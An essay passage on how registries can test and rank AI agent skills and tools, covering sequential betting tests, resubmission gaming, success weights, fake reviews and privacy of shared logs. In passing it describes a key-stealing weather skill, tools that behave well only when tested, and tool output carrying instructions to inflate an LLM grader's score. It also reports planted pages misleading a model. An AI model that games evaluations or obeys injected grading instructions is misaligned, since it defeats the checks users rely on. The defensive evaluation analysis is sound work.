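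The agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without. The difference $D$ is 1 if only the attempt with the skill passes, −1 if only the other one passes, and 0 if the results match. The registry then keeps score as if it were betting on the skill, starting with $1:

$$K_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{2}D_i\right)$$

$K_n$ is the money after $n$ tasks and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If $\lambda$ is 1/2, a win multiplies the money by 1.25 and a loss by 0.75. The registry admits the skill if the money reaches $20, which takes 14 straight wins. A useless skill has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there, however often the registry looks at the score. (The final version mixes bets of different sizes.)

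An ordinary significance test isn't designed for repeated checks. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a registry that reran the test after every task admitted up to 34.5% of useless skills instead of 5%. The figure of 138 calls in the weather example is also based on a single check at the end.

Developers can also keep resubmitting a skill until it passes. A useless skill submitted 20 times got through 42.4% of the time when the registry gave each version a separate exam. The rate fell to 2.4% when each resubmission had to meet a stricter standard. This protection only works if the registry recognises the skill when it comes back under another name.

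The registry generates the exam tasks only after it has recorded the skill, so the developer can't include the answers in it. In live tests costing under $10 each, the exam rejected a skill that contained answers to public examples and admitted all three published skills in one set. In another set, built on a Google DeepMind task generator, none of the published mathematics skills helped, and none were admitted. But the typical helpful skill in SkillsBench would need about 56 tasks to pass, or 135 if the registry also limits false admissions across its whole library, and the benchmark has 18 paired results per skill. A pass also applies only to the model that took the exam.

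Zep, a company that sells memory systems for agents, keeps scoring skills after admission. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a service that writes skills from an agent's successful attempts. An agent's own report of success doesn't count. A tool, a person or an outside system that the customer has authorised must confirm it. Search results then depend partly on a weight:

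$$w=\frac{k\,\frac{n}{n+1}+s}{k+t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, $t$ is the number of later uses with a confirmed outcome, $s$ is how many of those uses succeeded, and $k$ sets how much the original evidence counts. If $k$ is 10 and $n$ is 1, a new skill with 19 successes in 20 uses gets 0.80, and an older one with 850 in 1,000 gets 0.85. The new skill ranks lower, all else being equal, even though it has the better success rate. If agents call only the top result, it may never get the uses it needs to catch up. Chu and colleagues' bonus favors new tools instead, which makes sense for a weather service, but caution is safer for a tool that reads mail.

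Skills written from a strong model's successes raised three weaker models' pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks the strong model had already solved. Those tests didn't use the service's search, so they don't show whether the weight helps agents find better skills.

### Good records for bad tools

A tool's answer can be in the right format and still be wrong. An agent can check a weather forecast against the next day's temperature, but it has no such check for legal advice or a translation into a language the user can't read. Chu and colleagues' router uses a small language model to grade answers. In a limited test, this model did nearly as well as a much larger one, but any such grader reads text supplied by the tool, which could include flattery or instructions to raise its grade.

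A clear final outcome may not show which tool was responsible. If an agent planning a trip gets the weather right but books the wrong hotel, the whole task fails. Counting that failure against the weather tool would be a mistake, and Li warns against giving every step the same score as the final result.

A tool's record of results may miss harm that comes later. Rankaj, the weather skill that stole users' keys, returned real forecasts and would have earned an excellent success rate. Tools that behave well only when tested would also score well in a registry's tests. Li's system therefore checks permissions before it ranks any tools, and no predicted success can override a refusal. This would limit what a malicious tool could steal, though it wouldn't identify the tool as malicious.

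### Fake customers and private logs

Fake users can report good results as easily as they can download a skill. If the 85% weather tool had 850 successes in 1,000 real calls, its developer would need 2,000 fake successes to raise its record to 95%. Pulling a rival with 950 successes in 1,000 calls down to 85% would take only about 118 fake failures. If the weather tool had just 17 successes in 20 calls, 40 fake successes would raise its record to 95%.

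This kind of manipulation already happens. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating AI agents on blockchains. On Ethereum, suspected fake accounts had left feedback for 81% of the agents that had a valid registration and offered a service, the highest share of any group.

A registry can avoid much of this by using only its own tests and reports from verified customers. An agent can also rely on its own history, which strangers can't pad with fake calls. But one person's agent might need months to make 138 weather requests, so it's useful for agents to share some of their history.

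Shared logs create a privacy problem. Even weather requests can show where someone plans to travel, and requests to a mail tool reveal far more. Google (2025) raised the same issue about search data, arguing in a brief after the court's September 2025 remedies opinion that letting competitors sell or pass on its user data would violate users' privacy. Zep keeps each customer's records separate by default, which protects customers' privacy but leaves less evidence for everyone else. Agents could share only counts of successes and failures, but then nobody could tell whether a tool had received harder requests.

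### New and rare tools

Testing the 1.3 million MCP tools counted earlier, at 138 calls each, would take about 180 million calls. At one cent a call, that would cost $1.8 million, which a large company could afford. Writing suitable tasks and checking the answers would probably cost far more. The results would also go out of date. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* cites a study in which 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing servers disappeared within three days.

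Google also has too little evidence about rare searches, even though it receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. It fills gaps in its click data with language models that generalise from other searches. A registry could likewise estimate a new tool's quality from similar tools, but it would have to judge similarity partly from the new tool's description, and a developer could write a description like that of the best tool in the category.

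### Why documents are harder

A forecast for Tokyo can be checked by the next evening, but a web page that recommends a restaurant in Austin may never have one right answer to be checked against. A searcher who clicks on that page and doesn't return to the search results may simply have believed it, so clicks are better evidence that a page satisfied people than that it was true. The page about the invented hot-dog contest, for example, could have satisfied every reader who had no reason to doubt it.

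Agents can test some documents by running a page's installation command in an isolated environment or comparing a quoted price with the one at checkout. For most other claims, an agent has to look for agreement in other documents, and three planted pages that agreed were enough to mislead Gemini 3 Flash in most trials. Agents also leave less evidence than searchers do. The user sees only the finished answer and, if it is wrong, may not know which page caused the error.
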